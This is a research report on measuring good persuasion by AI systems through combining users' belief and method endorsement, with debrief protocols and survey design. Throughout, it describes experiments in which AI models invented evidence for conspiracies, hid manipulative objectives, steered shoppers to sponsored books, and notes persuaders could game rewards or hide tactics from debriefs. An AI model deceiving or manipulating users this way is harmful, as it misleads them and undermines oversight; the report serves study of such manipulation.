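# Combining belief endorsement and method endorsement into one score for AI persuaders

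## The two ratings and why they get combined

An AI persuader is an AI system that changes what a user believes through conversation, whether or not anyone designed it to. In experiments, such systems have talked people out of conspiracy theories and into them. Anyone who builds or judges a persuader needs a way to measure good persuasion. The most obvious measure, how far the belief moved, doesn't distinguish a sound explanation from a successful lie. One alternative is to later ask the user to rate both the new belief and the way the AI brought it about, then combine the two ratings into a single score.

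In one of the experiments in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), an American participant was unsure whether the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and rated the claim at 49 on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers had instructed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to argue for the claim, and it supplied invented evidence. During the conversation, the participant went from vague worry to calling for collective action, and afterwards rated the claim at 99. GPT-4o then rebutted the false claims in a second conversation, after which the participant's rating fell to 10.

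Suppose someone also asked this participant whether they stand by what they now believe, and whether they approve of how the AI brought them to it. The first answer is the belief endorsement, b, and the second is the method endorsement, m. Both run from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). They are separate from the belief shift, which is the later rating minus the earlier one, here 50 points. A person can stand firmly by the new belief or disown it the next day, whether they moved five points or fifty.

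The ratings depend heavily on when users answer the questions. This participant would presumably have given a high b right after the first chat and a low one after the correction. The difference was the debrief, which is what users learn after the conversation about the AI's goal, its instructions, its tactics and any false claims it made. A composite score is any single number computed from b and m, so it also depends on what the user knew when answering.

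### Four combinations

In the best case, a user endorses both her new belief and the method the AI used to persuade her. For example, someone might half believe that the moon landings were faked until an AI answers her particular doubts with accurate evidence. A week later, having read the AI's instructions, she still accepts that the landings happened and thinks the AI treated her fairly. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI dialogues that reduce conspiracy beliefs, includes accounts from people who may be in roughly this position. The researchers coded answers from 584 participants whose belief had fallen and who explained what they had found persuasive. The answers pointed to evidence and reasoning. About 15% of these participants also voiced a criticism, including 22% of those whose belief had fallen by 20 points or less and 6% of those whose belief had fallen further. This evidence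 is only suggestive, because explaining what persuaded you is not quite the same as approving of it.

An AI health coach might tell a smoker that people with her test results die within two years. This convinces her that she has to stop, and she does. Later she finds out that the coach made the figure up. She is glad to have quit but furious about how the coach persuaded her, so b is near 1 and m is near 0. Real persuasion is often mixed in this way. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and shames the client's body in the same session.

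Some evidence from a neighbouring setting suggests that people do hold such split attitudes. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), people wrote paragraphs of political opinion and then edited an AI's version. They preferred the AI's version in 63% of cases, although it made their politics look more extreme to readers and they disliked the idea of AI doing that (average tolerance 35 out of 100). Warning them in advance made no reliable difference to their preference. The same people therefore accepted a product while objecting to part of what the AI had done. The parallel is loose, because they objected to a feature of the text itself and not to how anyone persuaded them.

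In an example of the reverse split, an AI sets out the case that a four-day week raises output, with sources and the main counterarguments, and a manager comes to agree. A month later, a colleague points out that the trials had no control groups, and the manager stops believing it. He has no complaint about the conversation, so m is near 1, but he has rejected the belief, so b is near 0.

The chemtrails participant probably ends up endorsing neither the belief nor the method, though Costello and colleagues re-asked only about the belief. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to collecting both answers. Its 488 participants sought advice from an AI with a harmful hidden objective, and about half saw on-screen warnings about the AI's tactics. The 250 who saw no warnings moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the AI's goal and rated their trust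 in its good intentions at 5.02 out of 7. After the researchers revealed the hidden incentive, ratings of the advice's accuracy fell from 4.91 to 3.93, and the stated intention to act on it fell from 4.24 to 3.63. The researchers didn't ask about the belief again, so these data don't show how many participants kept the belief but rejected the method.

### What each rating misses

A manipulated person may sincerely stand by the planted belief. Before a debrief this is close to inevitable, since successful deception feels like learning something. A debrief helps, but by varying amounts. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, a correction that went through the AI's false claims one by one cut belief by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points below where it had started. *Enhancing misinformation correction* had a worse result. Of 876 participants, 504 shifted their opinion in the direction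 of some misinformation, and 364 of those 504 (72%) still held a shifted opinion after the researchers retracted it. A high b after a retraction can therefore mean either that the user has reconsidered and agrees, or that the belief has persisted despite the retraction.

Choices show a similar ambiguity. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let people pick an e-book while a chatbot steered them towards randomly chosen sponsored titles. With the chatbot, 61.2% picked a sponsored book, compared with 22.4% using an ordinary search page. Participants could then swap their book for a dollar, and roughly a third kept the book. After the researchers disclosed the steering, that share fell by only about 5 percentage points, so about six in seven of those who had kept their book still did. Their decision may be reasonable, since a book can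 be worth having even if somebody was paid to recommend it, and the disclosure gave no reason to think the book was bad. But b alone would barely penalise the steering.

Method endorsement has a different gap, since a fair and pleasant conversation can still leave someone with a false belief. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish between harm in the process of persuasion and harm in its outcome. Their example is a person who hears good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal but has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. A persuader with a high m and a poor grasp of the facts would regularly cause errors like this.

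Another problem is that m records the user's impression of the method, and that impression can favour an AI that lies. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, 26.5% of the checkable claims from the AI promoting conspiracies were plainly false, compared with 11.8% from the AI arguing against them. Yet before any debrief, participants rated the promoter's arguments as stronger (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5) and its manner as more collaborative. The researchers suggest that people had picked theories they found partly credible, so the promoter flattered their judgement and the debunker challenged it. The ratings may also reflect a halo effect, a general good or bad feeling that moves both m and b. If this effect is strong, asking for m as well as b adds little information.

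The basic argument for using both ratings is that each catches some of what the other misses. But if the manipulation is good enough and the user never learns of it, b and m will both be high.

### The precedent in theories of autonomy

Philosophers who write about personal autonomy, meaning roughly what makes a person's desires and choices her own, proposed a similar pair of requirements decades ago. Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, holds that a person is autonomous when he identifies with the influences that motivate him. He adds that the process of identification must have procedural independence, meaning that nothing subverted the person's capacity to reflect during it. Dworkin (1988), in the *Epilogue* to *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy*, contrasts hypnotic suggestion and deception with true information and rational inquiry, and concedes that the criteria for distinguishing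 them still need work.

Belief endorsement is a reasonable stand-in for identification, if we extend the account from desires to beliefs. m is a weaker stand-in for procedural independence, which depends on how the influence actually worked, and a user can be mistaken about that. Her approval is evidence that the influence preserved her procedural independence, but not very strong evidence if she hasn't been debriefed.

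Dworkin joins his requirements with an "and". Suppose a hypnotist plants a desire and the subject adores it. On this account she isn't autonomous with respect to that desire, and adoring it twice as much wouldn't bring her any closer. An average behaves quite differently: a b of 1 and an m of 0 average to 0.5, the same as two lukewarm answers of 0.5, so enthusiasm for the belief buys off the objection to the method. A rule closer to Dworkin's structure is a gate, which gives no credit for b unless m reaches a set threshold, or the reverse. (This doesn't settle which formula to use. Dworkin was analysing a concept, and somebody with noisy survey answers has other things to worry about.)

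Meeting both of Dworkin's conditions may not be enough either. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, argues that some people meet them and still clearly lack autonomy, drawing on the butler Stevens in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day* and Isabel Archer in Henry James's *The Portrait of a Lady*.

In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, John Christman builds the history of a desire into a single question: would a person disavow a trait if she learned how she came by it? If she would, she is not autonomous with respect to that trait. His example is a devoted revolutionary who discovers that she is devoted only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her. If she would now repudiate the devotion, it was never properly hers. Christman is explicit that the test concerns her attitude to the trait given its history, not her attitude to the history itself. A person can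 think her upbringing was too strict and still accept how she turned out.

The smoker passes this test because, although she resents the scare story, she doesn't disavow the belief it left her with. If Christman is right, we should use b, taken after a thorough debrief, and m adds nothing. The best answer to this real challenge to the composite score is that Christman's test and the score assess different things. Christman asks whether the belief is now the smoker's own, and it may well be. A persuader's score is about the persuader's conduct, and a coach who invents a prognosis has done something wrong even if the patient ends up better off and knows it. El-Sayed and colleagues report that philosophers commonly treat manipulation as a wrong in itself, though one that other considerations can outweigh. Anyone who accepts this view has a reason to keep m.

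A more serious objection applies to every account that relies on endorsement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), if someone has manipulated or oppressed a person, her reflective judgements about herself may be as tainted as the desires she is reflecting on. One could ask whether she endorses her endorsement, but that judgement needs checking too, and the regress never ends. Harry Frankfurt answered that it ends when a person identifies with a desire decisively, believing that no further accurate inquiry would change her mind. Christman's 1988 survey, *Constructing the Inner Citadel*, replies with a counterexample in which a hypnotist plants a desire along with an instruction to go on identifying with it even after hearing about the hypnosis, so the subject identifies with the planted desire decisively.

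Christman responds to the regress by requiring that the reflection not take place under influences that guarantee its result, such as drugs, intimidation or an education that leaves no room for questions. This stops the regress because the condition is a fact about the person's situation, not another act of approval, but somebody other than the user has to judge whether it holds. So when scoring persuaders, asking the user more questions won't expose a manipulation that also shaped the answers. A transcript audit, in which people or a model check the conversation for false claims and manipulative tactics, at least doesn't depend on the user's state of mind.

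### One number or two

Whether b and m need combining depends on what the score is for. Training a persuader usually means changing its behaviour to increase a number called the reward. The training process has to rank one conversation above another, so its designers must reduce everything they care about to one number per conversation. For example, *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) trains a persuader against a simulated listener. It rewards the persuader for the change in the listener's belief at each turn, then adds one term for reaching the goal and another for strategy at the end of the conversation. The total includes no human ratings.

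Training can sacrifice whatever the reward leaves out. Reward hacking means raising the reward in ways its designers did not want, and rewarding belief shift encourages this. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that training on persuasive outcomes alone substantially increased misaligned behaviour. Combining b and m is an attempt to leave out less, though a system can also learn to raise the combined score in unwanted ways.

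Evaluation doesn't require a combined score. Someone comparing finished systems can report b and m side by side. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) similarly separates changes in belief from changes in behaviour, and people whose existing view grew stronger from people who switched sides. If a headline figure is necessary, the joint endorsement rate, the share of users who endorse both the belief and the method, is easier to interpret than an average. Calculating it requires both answers from each person, because the two separate rates aren't enough. If 60% of users endorse the belief and 60% endorse the method, the share who endorse both could be anything from 20% to 60%.

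As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained or ranked persuaders using this exact pair of ratings. This report relies on calculations and on related evidence from experiments that track belief through a deceptive chat and its correction, ratings of AI advice before and after a debrief, studies of steered choices and AI-assisted writing, and training runs that used other rewards.

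## Collecting the two ratings from users

Four experiments from 2026 each included part of the procedure for collecting b and m, and a designer can borrow from all of them. The user rates the belief, talks to the AI, rates the belief again, reads the debrief, and only then gives b and m. The wording below is one way to ask for them.

| Step | What the user sees | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Belief before | "How true do you think this statement is?" | 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true) |
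| 2. Conversation | The AI discusses the statement with the user | None |
| 3. Belief after | Same question as step 1 | 0 to 100 |
| 4. Debrief | An account of what the AI was doing, then: "What did the AI want you to believe?" | Free text |
| 5. Belief now | Same question as step 1 | 0 to 100 |
| 6. Belief endorsement (b) | "After the conversation you rated this statement at 80. Knowing what you know now, how far do you stand by that view?" | 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely) |
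| 7. Method endorsement (m) | "Leave aside whether the AI was right. How far do you approve of the way it set about changing your mind?" | 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely) |

Dividing the last two answers by 10 gives b and m.

Step 1 needs a specific statement. Costello and colleagues had each participant describe a conspiracy theory in their own words, and an AI model condensed the description into one sentence for the participant to rate. Smith and colleagues used eight fixed statements, including one that companies generally act in users' best interests. Fixed statements make users easier to compare, but may miss what a particular person cares about. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) averaged each participant's answers to three questions about whether they supported a policy, thought it was a bad idea, and expected it to have good consequences.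 Averaging reduces the effect of noise in any single answer.

The b question reminds users of their earlier rating, because people can't stand by a view they have forgotten holding. The reminder has a cost, since people like to look consistent and may defend an 80 simply because it is on the screen. Step 5 therefore comes first and has no reminder. It also allows a rough check on b, namely the share of the original shift that survives:

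(belief now − belief before) / (belief after − belief before)

For the chemtrails participant, who went from 49 to 99 and then to 10, this is −39/50, or −0.78. The negative value means the participant ended up more sceptical than at the start. The check is unreliable when the shift is small. Someone who went from 60 to 64 and back to 62 scores 0.5, but the initial 4-point shift may have been noise.

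The m question has to be only about the method. Existing surveys tend to measure related things instead. Smith and colleagues asked whether the assistant was ethical, which is a judgement of the AI itself, and whether its advice was accurate, which is closer to b. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, whose chatbot spoke for a political campaign, came closer to measuring m. Their participants rated how far they agreed that this was an acceptable campaign approach, that it felt manipulative, and that campaigns shouldn't operate this way. Agreement with the last two statements lowers the score, so people who agree with everything don't get a high one. A designer with room for three questions about m could adapt these.

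People in experiments may also be more forgiving than ordinary users. Costello and colleagues' consent form warned that some of the information might be inaccurate, and Salvi and colleagues recruited only people who had agreed to take part in studies involving deception. Participants who were misled may therefore blame the researchers, or nobody, rather than the persuader. An m measured in an experiment is probably somewhat higher than the one ordinary users would give the same persuader.

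### Why the debrief comes first

Ratings collected before a debrief can favour an AI that lies, as they did in the first experiment by Costello and colleagues. The 1,092 American participants had each rated their chosen theory between 25 and 75 out of 100. They talked to a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. The researchers randomly assigned it to argue for or against the theory, and allowed it to invent evidence either way. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1, a difference in size that could easily be due to chance.

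Participants then judged the AI while still unaware of its instructions. They found the promoter's arguments stronger and its manner more collaborative, and gave it more credit for telling them something new (6.15 out of 10, against 5.14 for the debunker). When asked directly about bias, they gave the two similar ratings (0.14 for the promoter and 0.19 for the debunker, on a scale from −2 to 2). Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after the kind that promoted the conspiracy.

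The second experiment, with 814 participants and the standard GPT-4o, produced much the same pattern. However, when the researchers pooled all four experiments and kept only conversations in which the AI did as instructed, users rated the debunker 0.23 standard deviations higher. That gap didn't reliably depend on how false the AI's claims were. So users don't always rate the deceiver higher before a debrief, but their ratings seem to depend on a lot besides honesty, and which AI they favour can change with the model and its instructions.

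A simpler reason to wait, found by Salvi and colleagues, is that most users don't notice the persuasion. Only 22.3% of shoppers whose chatbot pushed sponsored books reported any bias, and this fell to 14.6% when the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent. Shoppers rated their overall experience with the chatbot that pushed sponsored books at 4.16 out of 5, the same rating given by shoppers whose chatbot listed a sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. If the researchers had asked for m at that point, most shoppers would have been rating a method they didn't know about.

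### Separating disclosure from correction

In Costello and colleagues' debrief, participants who had talked to the promoter read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information and confirmed that they understood this. They then talked to a new instance of GPT-4o, which had the whole transcript and the promoter's instructions and was set up to rebut each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, ending below its starting level both times.

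The researchers asked for the new belief rating only after both disclosing the deception and presenting the rebuttal, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the fall. If most of the fall came from the disclosure, participants were distrusting the persuader, and b might fall just as far for a persuader whose every claim was true. If most of it came from the rebuttal, participants were responding to evidence about the topic, which is closer to what b should capture. Either could also explain why belief ended up below its starting point, since participants may have found the rebuttal convincing or reasoned that a theory must be weak if it needs invented evidence.

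A two-stage debrief would separate the two:

1. The first stage covers the AI's goal, its instructions and its tactics, and takes no position on the topic. The user then answers steps 5 to 7.
2. The second stage identifies the false claims, gives the correct information and adds important evidence that the AI left out. The user answers the same questions again.

By itself, this shows only what correction adds once users know about the deception. To learn what correction does without disclosure, researchers should give a random half of users the stages in reverse order. Everyone still gets the full debrief by the end. The separation won't be perfect, because learning that a claim was false also tells users something about whoever made it, but it doesn't tell them that the AI was instructed to deceive. Individual belief shifts in Smith and colleagues' unwarned group had a standard deviation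 of 25 points, so reliably detecting a 5-point difference between the two orders would take about 400 users in each.

After such a study, routine scoring can use a single order, with disclosure first. The score should use the b and m that users give after the second stage, because inventing evidence is part of the method and users don't learn which evidence was invented until then. The earlier answers are still useful as a diagnostic. If a transcript audit found nothing false or misleadingly one-sided in a conversation, m should hardly change between the stages. If it drops anyway, users are probably rating the method lower because the conclusion now looks weaker.

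The correction is an attempt to persuade, so b depends partly on how persuasive the corrector is. Anyone comparing several persuaders should use the same corrector for all of them and check that it doesn't undo the effects of honest conversations. Costello and colleagues' fourth experiment included such a check. Participants in both groups had the corrective conversation, which reversed the effect of promoting a conspiracy but preserved the effect of debunking one.

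### What disclosure does by itself

Two of the experiments give some idea of what the first stage might do without the second, although both informed people before or during the conversation rather than after it.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 UK adults each talk with GPT-5.6-terra, an OpenAI model, about one of 60 policies. The chatbot was told to win support for the policy with facts and evidence and not to reveal that aim. One group saw no notice. A second saw a label, modelled on an EU AI Act rule that took effect in August 2026, saying that they were talking to an AI. A third saw the label, the position the chatbot would argue for, and its instructions, including the one to hide its goal.

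Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no notice, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the fuller disclosure. The label probably made no difference because 98% of the people who hadn't seen one already knew they were talking to an AI. Compared with the label, the fuller disclosure raised perceived manipulation by 0.62 points on a 7-point scale and made people feel about 5 points colder towards the chatbot on a 100-point scale. It also made people rate the campaign's approach as less acceptable, by 0.34 points out of 7, and raised support for penalising the campaign by a similar amount. It had no reliable effect on anger.

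Acceptability depended much more on what people already thought of the policy than on the disclosure. Someone who began fully in favour would rate the campaign's approach an estimated 1.4 points more acceptable than someone who began fully opposed, roughly four times the effect of the disclosure. This influence is also why the m question asks users to leave aside whether the AI was right, though a halo effect may well persist despite that instruction.

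Smith and colleagues gave more detailed warnings. After the AI's third reply, users saw a notice that the AI could be manipulative. From then on, they could open any reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, with the name of the tactic, how it might be working on them and the hidden incentive it might serve. People with these warnings moved 3.3 points towards the AI's goal, compared with 15.3 for people without them. They trusted its good intentions less (3.51 out of 7 against 5.02) and rated it as less ethical (2.81 against 4.59) and its advice as more biased (5.55 against 4.30). Their intention to act on the advice also fell, but by less than their opinion of the AI did.

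Judgements of the AI moved much further here than in the policy experiment. The warnings cut perceived ethicality by 0.85 standard deviations, while Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure cut acceptability by 0.24 standard deviations. This is roughly what we would hope for from m, because Smith and colleagues' AI used emotional and social pressure towards harmful ends, whereas the policy chatbot mostly offered information. The evidence is weak, though, because the studies also differed in their questions, participants and the amount of detail they disclosed.

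In the policy experiment, a chatbot instructed to rely on facts lost half its effect once people knew its purpose. Part of this may be a fair reaction to the concealment, but the study can't separate that from a general dislike of being persuaded. Either way, a debrief is likely to lower b and m somewhat even for honest persuaders, so scores are comparable only between systems whose users had equally thorough debriefs.

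Advance disclosure can't replace the debrief because it changes the conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's informed participants argued back more and sent slightly more messages. To measure how a persuader affects unsuspecting users, a designer has to withhold the disclosure until step 4. If the product will always carry a warning, the test should include that warning.

### Question order and delay

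Users should rate their belief a second time immediately after the conversation, before answering any question about the AI. A question such as "did the AI try to manipulate you?" is a hint that it did. Costello and colleagues, Smith and colleagues, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr all asked about the belief first. Smith and colleagues also asked other questions between the opening belief ratings and the choice of topic, because earlier questions can influence later answers.

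It is less clear whether b or m should come first after the debrief. Someone who has just condemned the method may feel obliged to disown the belief, while standing by the belief first may lead someone to rate the method more leniently. In a study, it is sensible to randomise the order and compare the average ratings. If m is noticeably lower when it comes second, the questions are influencing each other. If a product can use only one order, asking for b first seems slightly better because it follows naturally from the belief rating in step 5, but this is a judgement call that none of these experiments tested.

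Delaying the question matters more for b than for m. All four experiments measured participants in a single sitting, so the last belief rating in the conspiracy experiments came minutes after a rebuttal. Some of those participants may have gone back to believing the conspiracy once they forgot the details. Other people, like the manager who learned about the missing control groups from a colleague, may change their minds later for good reasons. Asking for b again after a week or so would detect both kinds of change. The debrief should not wait, because people would be left with false beliefs that they might act on. Some users won't reply to the later question, and those who do may be the ones with the strongest feelings, so the immediate b is still necessary.

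The same delay gives users time to get over their first annoyance before they rate m, but they will also have forgotten much of the conversation, and an m from someone who can't remember the method is of little use. Asking for m once, right after the debrief and with the transcript still available, is probably enough.

### Watching what users do

Researchers can observe whether users act on a belief instead of asking whether they stand by it. Salvi and colleagues came close to this when they offered 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States a dollar instead of the book they had chosen. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books on display as sponsored. Participants chose sponsored books 22.4% of the time with a search page and 61.2% with a persuasive chatbot. Persuasion accounts for most of that rise, not the chat format, because a chatbot that listed sponsored books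 first but described them neutrally reached only 26.8%. Participants chose between the book and the dollar twice, the second time after learning the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored.

In the group with the pushy chatbot, the share keeping their book fell from 37.6% to 32.4%. The fall was small partly because the starting rate was low. Of 404 people, 252 had taken the dollar before they learned anything, so the measure can't register any further regret from them. Of the 152 who had kept their book, 26 (about one in six) now gave it up, though five people switching the other way partly offset this. The figures also include the 157 people who hadn't picked a sponsored book, who had less reason to reconsider. Among users of the search page, the share fell by only 1.2 points, which could be due to chance.

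Between 30% and 39% of people in every group kept their book instead of taking a dollar. The researchers take this as a sign of real conviction, since people whom the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else. But the choice may mostly reflect how much someone wants a dollar. When the researchers offered two dollars in a pilot, almost everyone took the money, so a b based on that version would have been close to zero for every persuader, good or bad.

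Even at the right price, keeping a product is only a stand-in for b. The belief was that a particular book suited the reader better than the others on display, and offering a dollar doesn't test that. Offering a free swap for any of the other books would be a better test. Someone who still wants the sponsored book after learning why the chatbot praised it is much closer to endorsing the belief.

Behaviour can also mislead in the other direction. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues had 1,272 people write a mock social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after talking to one of four newer models. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when arguing for the theory. The share of people willing to share a post supporting it rose by only 4 to 9 points, and none of these increases was statistically reliable. Debunking, by contrast,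 cut that share by about 24 points. People may hold a belief that they would be embarrassed to share, so posting would understate b for disreputable beliefs. (These posts came before the correction, so they tell us about the effect of the conversation and not about endorsement after a debrief.)

Behaviour works best as a check on belief endorsement (b). If nearly all of an AI health coach's users say they stand by their decision to quit smoking, but most are smoking again a month later, the b ratings need rechecking, although addiction could also explain the gap. A similar check on method endorsement (m) would let users choose, after the debrief, between the same AI and a different one for their next conversation. That choice will also reflect convenience and how well each AI writes, so it shouldn't replace the rating question.

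### What the debrief has to reveal

Users can only approve or disapprove of what they know about. For m to mean anything, the debrief has to include at least the following:

- **The goal, and whose goal it was.** Saying that the user talked to an AI isn't enough, as the policy experiment makes clear. The debrief should name the conclusion the AI was arguing for and who stood to gain. If the AI had no explicit instruction to persuade but its training rewarded it for changing minds, the debrief should explain that.
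- **Any concealment.** This includes instructions to hide the goal and permission to invent evidence.
- **The tactics, with the passages where they occurred.** Smith and colleagues' debrief revealed the hidden incentive and the fact that the researchers had told the AI to manipulate. After it, people who had also seen the detailed warnings still rated the advice as less accurate than the others did (3.15 against 3.93 out of 7). Their first impressions may have stuck, but seeing the actual phrases may also have taught them more than a general statement could.
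- **False claims and important omissions.** A list of false claims won't cover everything. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, just 5.9% of its claims for the conspiracies were clearly false, yet belief still rose by 4.6 points. Salvi and colleagues' chatbots rarely made things up either. The tactics that best predicted a sponsored choice were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly.

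Compiling the list of tactics is hard. When two of Smith's team independently labelled 100 replies, they agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier barely agreed with either of them. The team instead used the plan that the AI wrote before each reply, which named its tactic. That worked because the AI was following instructions to plan openly, but a persuader in training could learn to hide its tactics from the debrief. Using a transcript audit is safer, as is quoting the passage and describing it plainly rather than relying on the name of a tactic.

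Users also have to take in the debrief. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr kept their disclosure on screen for at least ten seconds, and 79.1% of the people who saw it could recall it correctly at the end of the survey. An m from the remaining fifth would hardly differ from an m given without a debrief, which is why step 4 ends with a question. Users who get it wrong should see the debrief again before they go on. They should not be dropped, because some persuaders may lose more users than others, which would make the comparison unfair.

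An adequate debrief for the smoker whose health coach invented a prognosis might read: "Your insurer told this AI to get you to stop smoking without telling you that this was its aim. The AI said that people with your test results die within two years. It made that up. Your doctor's estimate is below. The AI brought up your children twice after you asked it not to. It didn't mention that most people need several attempts to quit."

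## Testing whether the two ratings measure different things

Collecting both b and m is worthwhile only if most users can judge a method separately from its result, as the smoker with the invented prognosis did. Otherwise, the average of b and m will look better founded than it is.

The ratings b and m should correlate to some extent even if users judge each one perfectly, because honest methods should produce more beliefs that survive a debrief. A high correlation therefore wouldn't show whether the two ratings measure different things. To distinguish this expected correlation from a halo effect, researchers have to vary only the conclusion or only the method. Experiments on other kinds of influence have done both.

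### Same method, different conclusion

The clearest evidence of a halo comes from research on nudges. Nudges steer choices without restricting options or changing financial incentives, for example by enrolling employees in a pension plan automatically and letting them opt out. Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017), in *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions*, described nudges in neutral language and randomly varied the political example or the politician attached to them. Participants then rated how far they supported the technique in general, and how ethical, coercive and manipulative it was. The last two columns below show, in standard deviations, how much higher people at each political extreme would be expected to rate a nudge when the example or president suited their politics.

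| Participants | What varied | Very liberal | Very conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 462 US adults | Liberal or conservative policy goal, across five nudges | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| 355 US adults | Whether the Obama or Bush administration enforced a pension law | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 107 senior state and local officials | Automatic enrolment for food stamps or for tax breaks | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 48 US mayors | Automatic enrolment for safe-sex or intelligent-design classes | 0.86 | 1.00 |

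The researchers call this partisan nudge bias. The evidence is strongest in the first experiment. The mayors' result could be due to chance, and the pension result was borderline even after the researchers excluded 73 people who already knew about the law. But the effect was in the same direction in all four experiments, and experience in government didn't protect people from the bias.

In the first two experiments, the bias disappeared when descriptions had no political example or named no president. Participants' politics then had almost no correlation with their ratings (0.00 and −0.06), so liberals and conservatives apparently didn't disagree about nudges themselves.

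Tannenbaum and colleagues explicitly told participants to put the particular example aside, and the bias appeared anyway. The m question proposed earlier gives users much the same instruction, to leave aside whether the AI was right, so we shouldn't expect it to remove the halo.

Some participants had an opinion about the method itself. In the first experiment, people with more libertarian views rated nudges lower when there was no political example (correlation of −0.22). When there was an example, libertarian views mattered less (−0.10) than whether the participant liked the policy goal (0.30).

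The main limit of these experiments is that participants judged policies rather than changes in their own minds. The halo in m could be smaller or larger when users judge how an AI changed their beliefs. It could be smaller because a debriefed user knows what the AI did, which is much more information than a paragraph about a technique gives. But it could be larger because someone who has adopted the conclusion may not want to criticise the method, as that could feel like admitting to having been fooled.

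Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's policy experiment is closer to the case we care about. Participants' prior views mattered about four times as much as the disclosure when they judged the campaign's approach. The imbalance was smaller when they judged whether the chatbot had tried to manipulate them. On a 7-point scale, full opponents of a policy would rate attempted manipulation an estimated 0.94 points higher than full supporters would, while disclosure raised the rating by 0.62 points. This suggests that asking about specific conduct reduces the halo, although the researchers couldn't randomise people's prior views.

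Specific questions don't entirely stop a user's opinion of the conclusion from affecting their method rating. In *‘They Saw a Protest’*, everyone watched the same protest video. Half believed the demonstrators were opposing abortion outside a clinic, and half believed they were opposing the US military's "don't ask, don't tell" policy outside a recruitment facility. Within each half, people with opposing cultural outlooks disagreed sharply about whether the demonstrators had obstructed and threatened pedestrians. So a user who dislikes the conclusion may sincerely report pressure that other people wouldn't see in the transcript.

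Outside party politics, too, outcomes can affect how people judge a process. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated a 1988 experiment on the tendency to rate the same decision as better when it turns out well. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, measured a similar effect by showing 93 Facebook users four decisions each to remove a post or leave it up. They randomised both the decision and who had supposedly made it: a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Agreement with the decision moved ratings of the process's legitimacy by up to 7.4 points out of 20, while the largest difference between two processes, experts and the algorithm, was 1.8 points. The comparison somewhat favours agreement over process, because one of the five questions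 behind the rating asked about satisfaction with how the process had handled the decision.

### Same conclusion, different method

People distinguish between methods of influence when the conclusion stays the same. Niker, Reiner and Felsen (2018), in *Perceptions of Undue Influence Shed Light on the Folk Conception of Autonomy*, studied when people see an influence as undue, meaning it undermines their control over a decision. They asked 403 Americans to imagine that somebody had swayed them to vote against a mayor, either with or without giving reasons. Another 428 imagined an app that got them to eat more healthily, either by texting them reasons or by flashing subliminal images of healthy food.

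In both stories, people found influence without reasons more objectionable, more manipulative and less welcome. The resulting vote or diet was the same in both versions of each story, so feelings about the result can't explain the difference.

However, in the same study, people's view of the source also seemed to affect how much they objected to the method. They objected less to an influence from someone who shared their worldview, or from a health centre whose mission matched their interests. In the healthy eating story, they objected slightly less to subliminal images from a trusted centre than to reasoned messages from an unfamiliar one. Ratings of manipulation didn't show this reversal, which is another reason to ask about specific conduct and not only for general approval. Some of this leniency may be sensible, since a friend who shares your values is probably less likely to influence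 you in ways you don't want.

These stories were explicit about whether anybody had offered reasons, and Niker and colleagues excluded respondents who had misread that part. The study therefore shows that people can distinguish between methods when they know which one was used, as users should know after a debrief.

A comparison of persuaders with different goals is harder to interpret. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), participants rated an AI that sought donations for Save the Children as more ethical than one that tried to get money out of them by any means and for no particular cause. They may have been responding to the second AI's tactics or to its lack of a good cause.

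*Nudging against consent is effective but lowers welfare* (Gerver, Banerjee and John, 2024) provides the best evidence that people can accept a result while resenting how it came about. The researchers explained to 1,518 UK citizens what a nudge was and asked whether they consented to one. About 29% refused. The researchers nudged everyone anyway, by marking £2 as the default donation from extra survey winnings to a charity the participant chose. The default was kept by 66% of people who had refused and 68% of people who had consented.

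The researchers then told participants what they had done, including overriding any refusal. Only 7% of those who had refused and 6% of the others wanted to change their donation. On scales from 0 to 10, those who had refused rated their resentment of the nudge about 1.3 points higher than the others did, their approval of it about 0.85 points lower, and their happiness about 1.55 points lower. But their regret over the donation was only about 0.2 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

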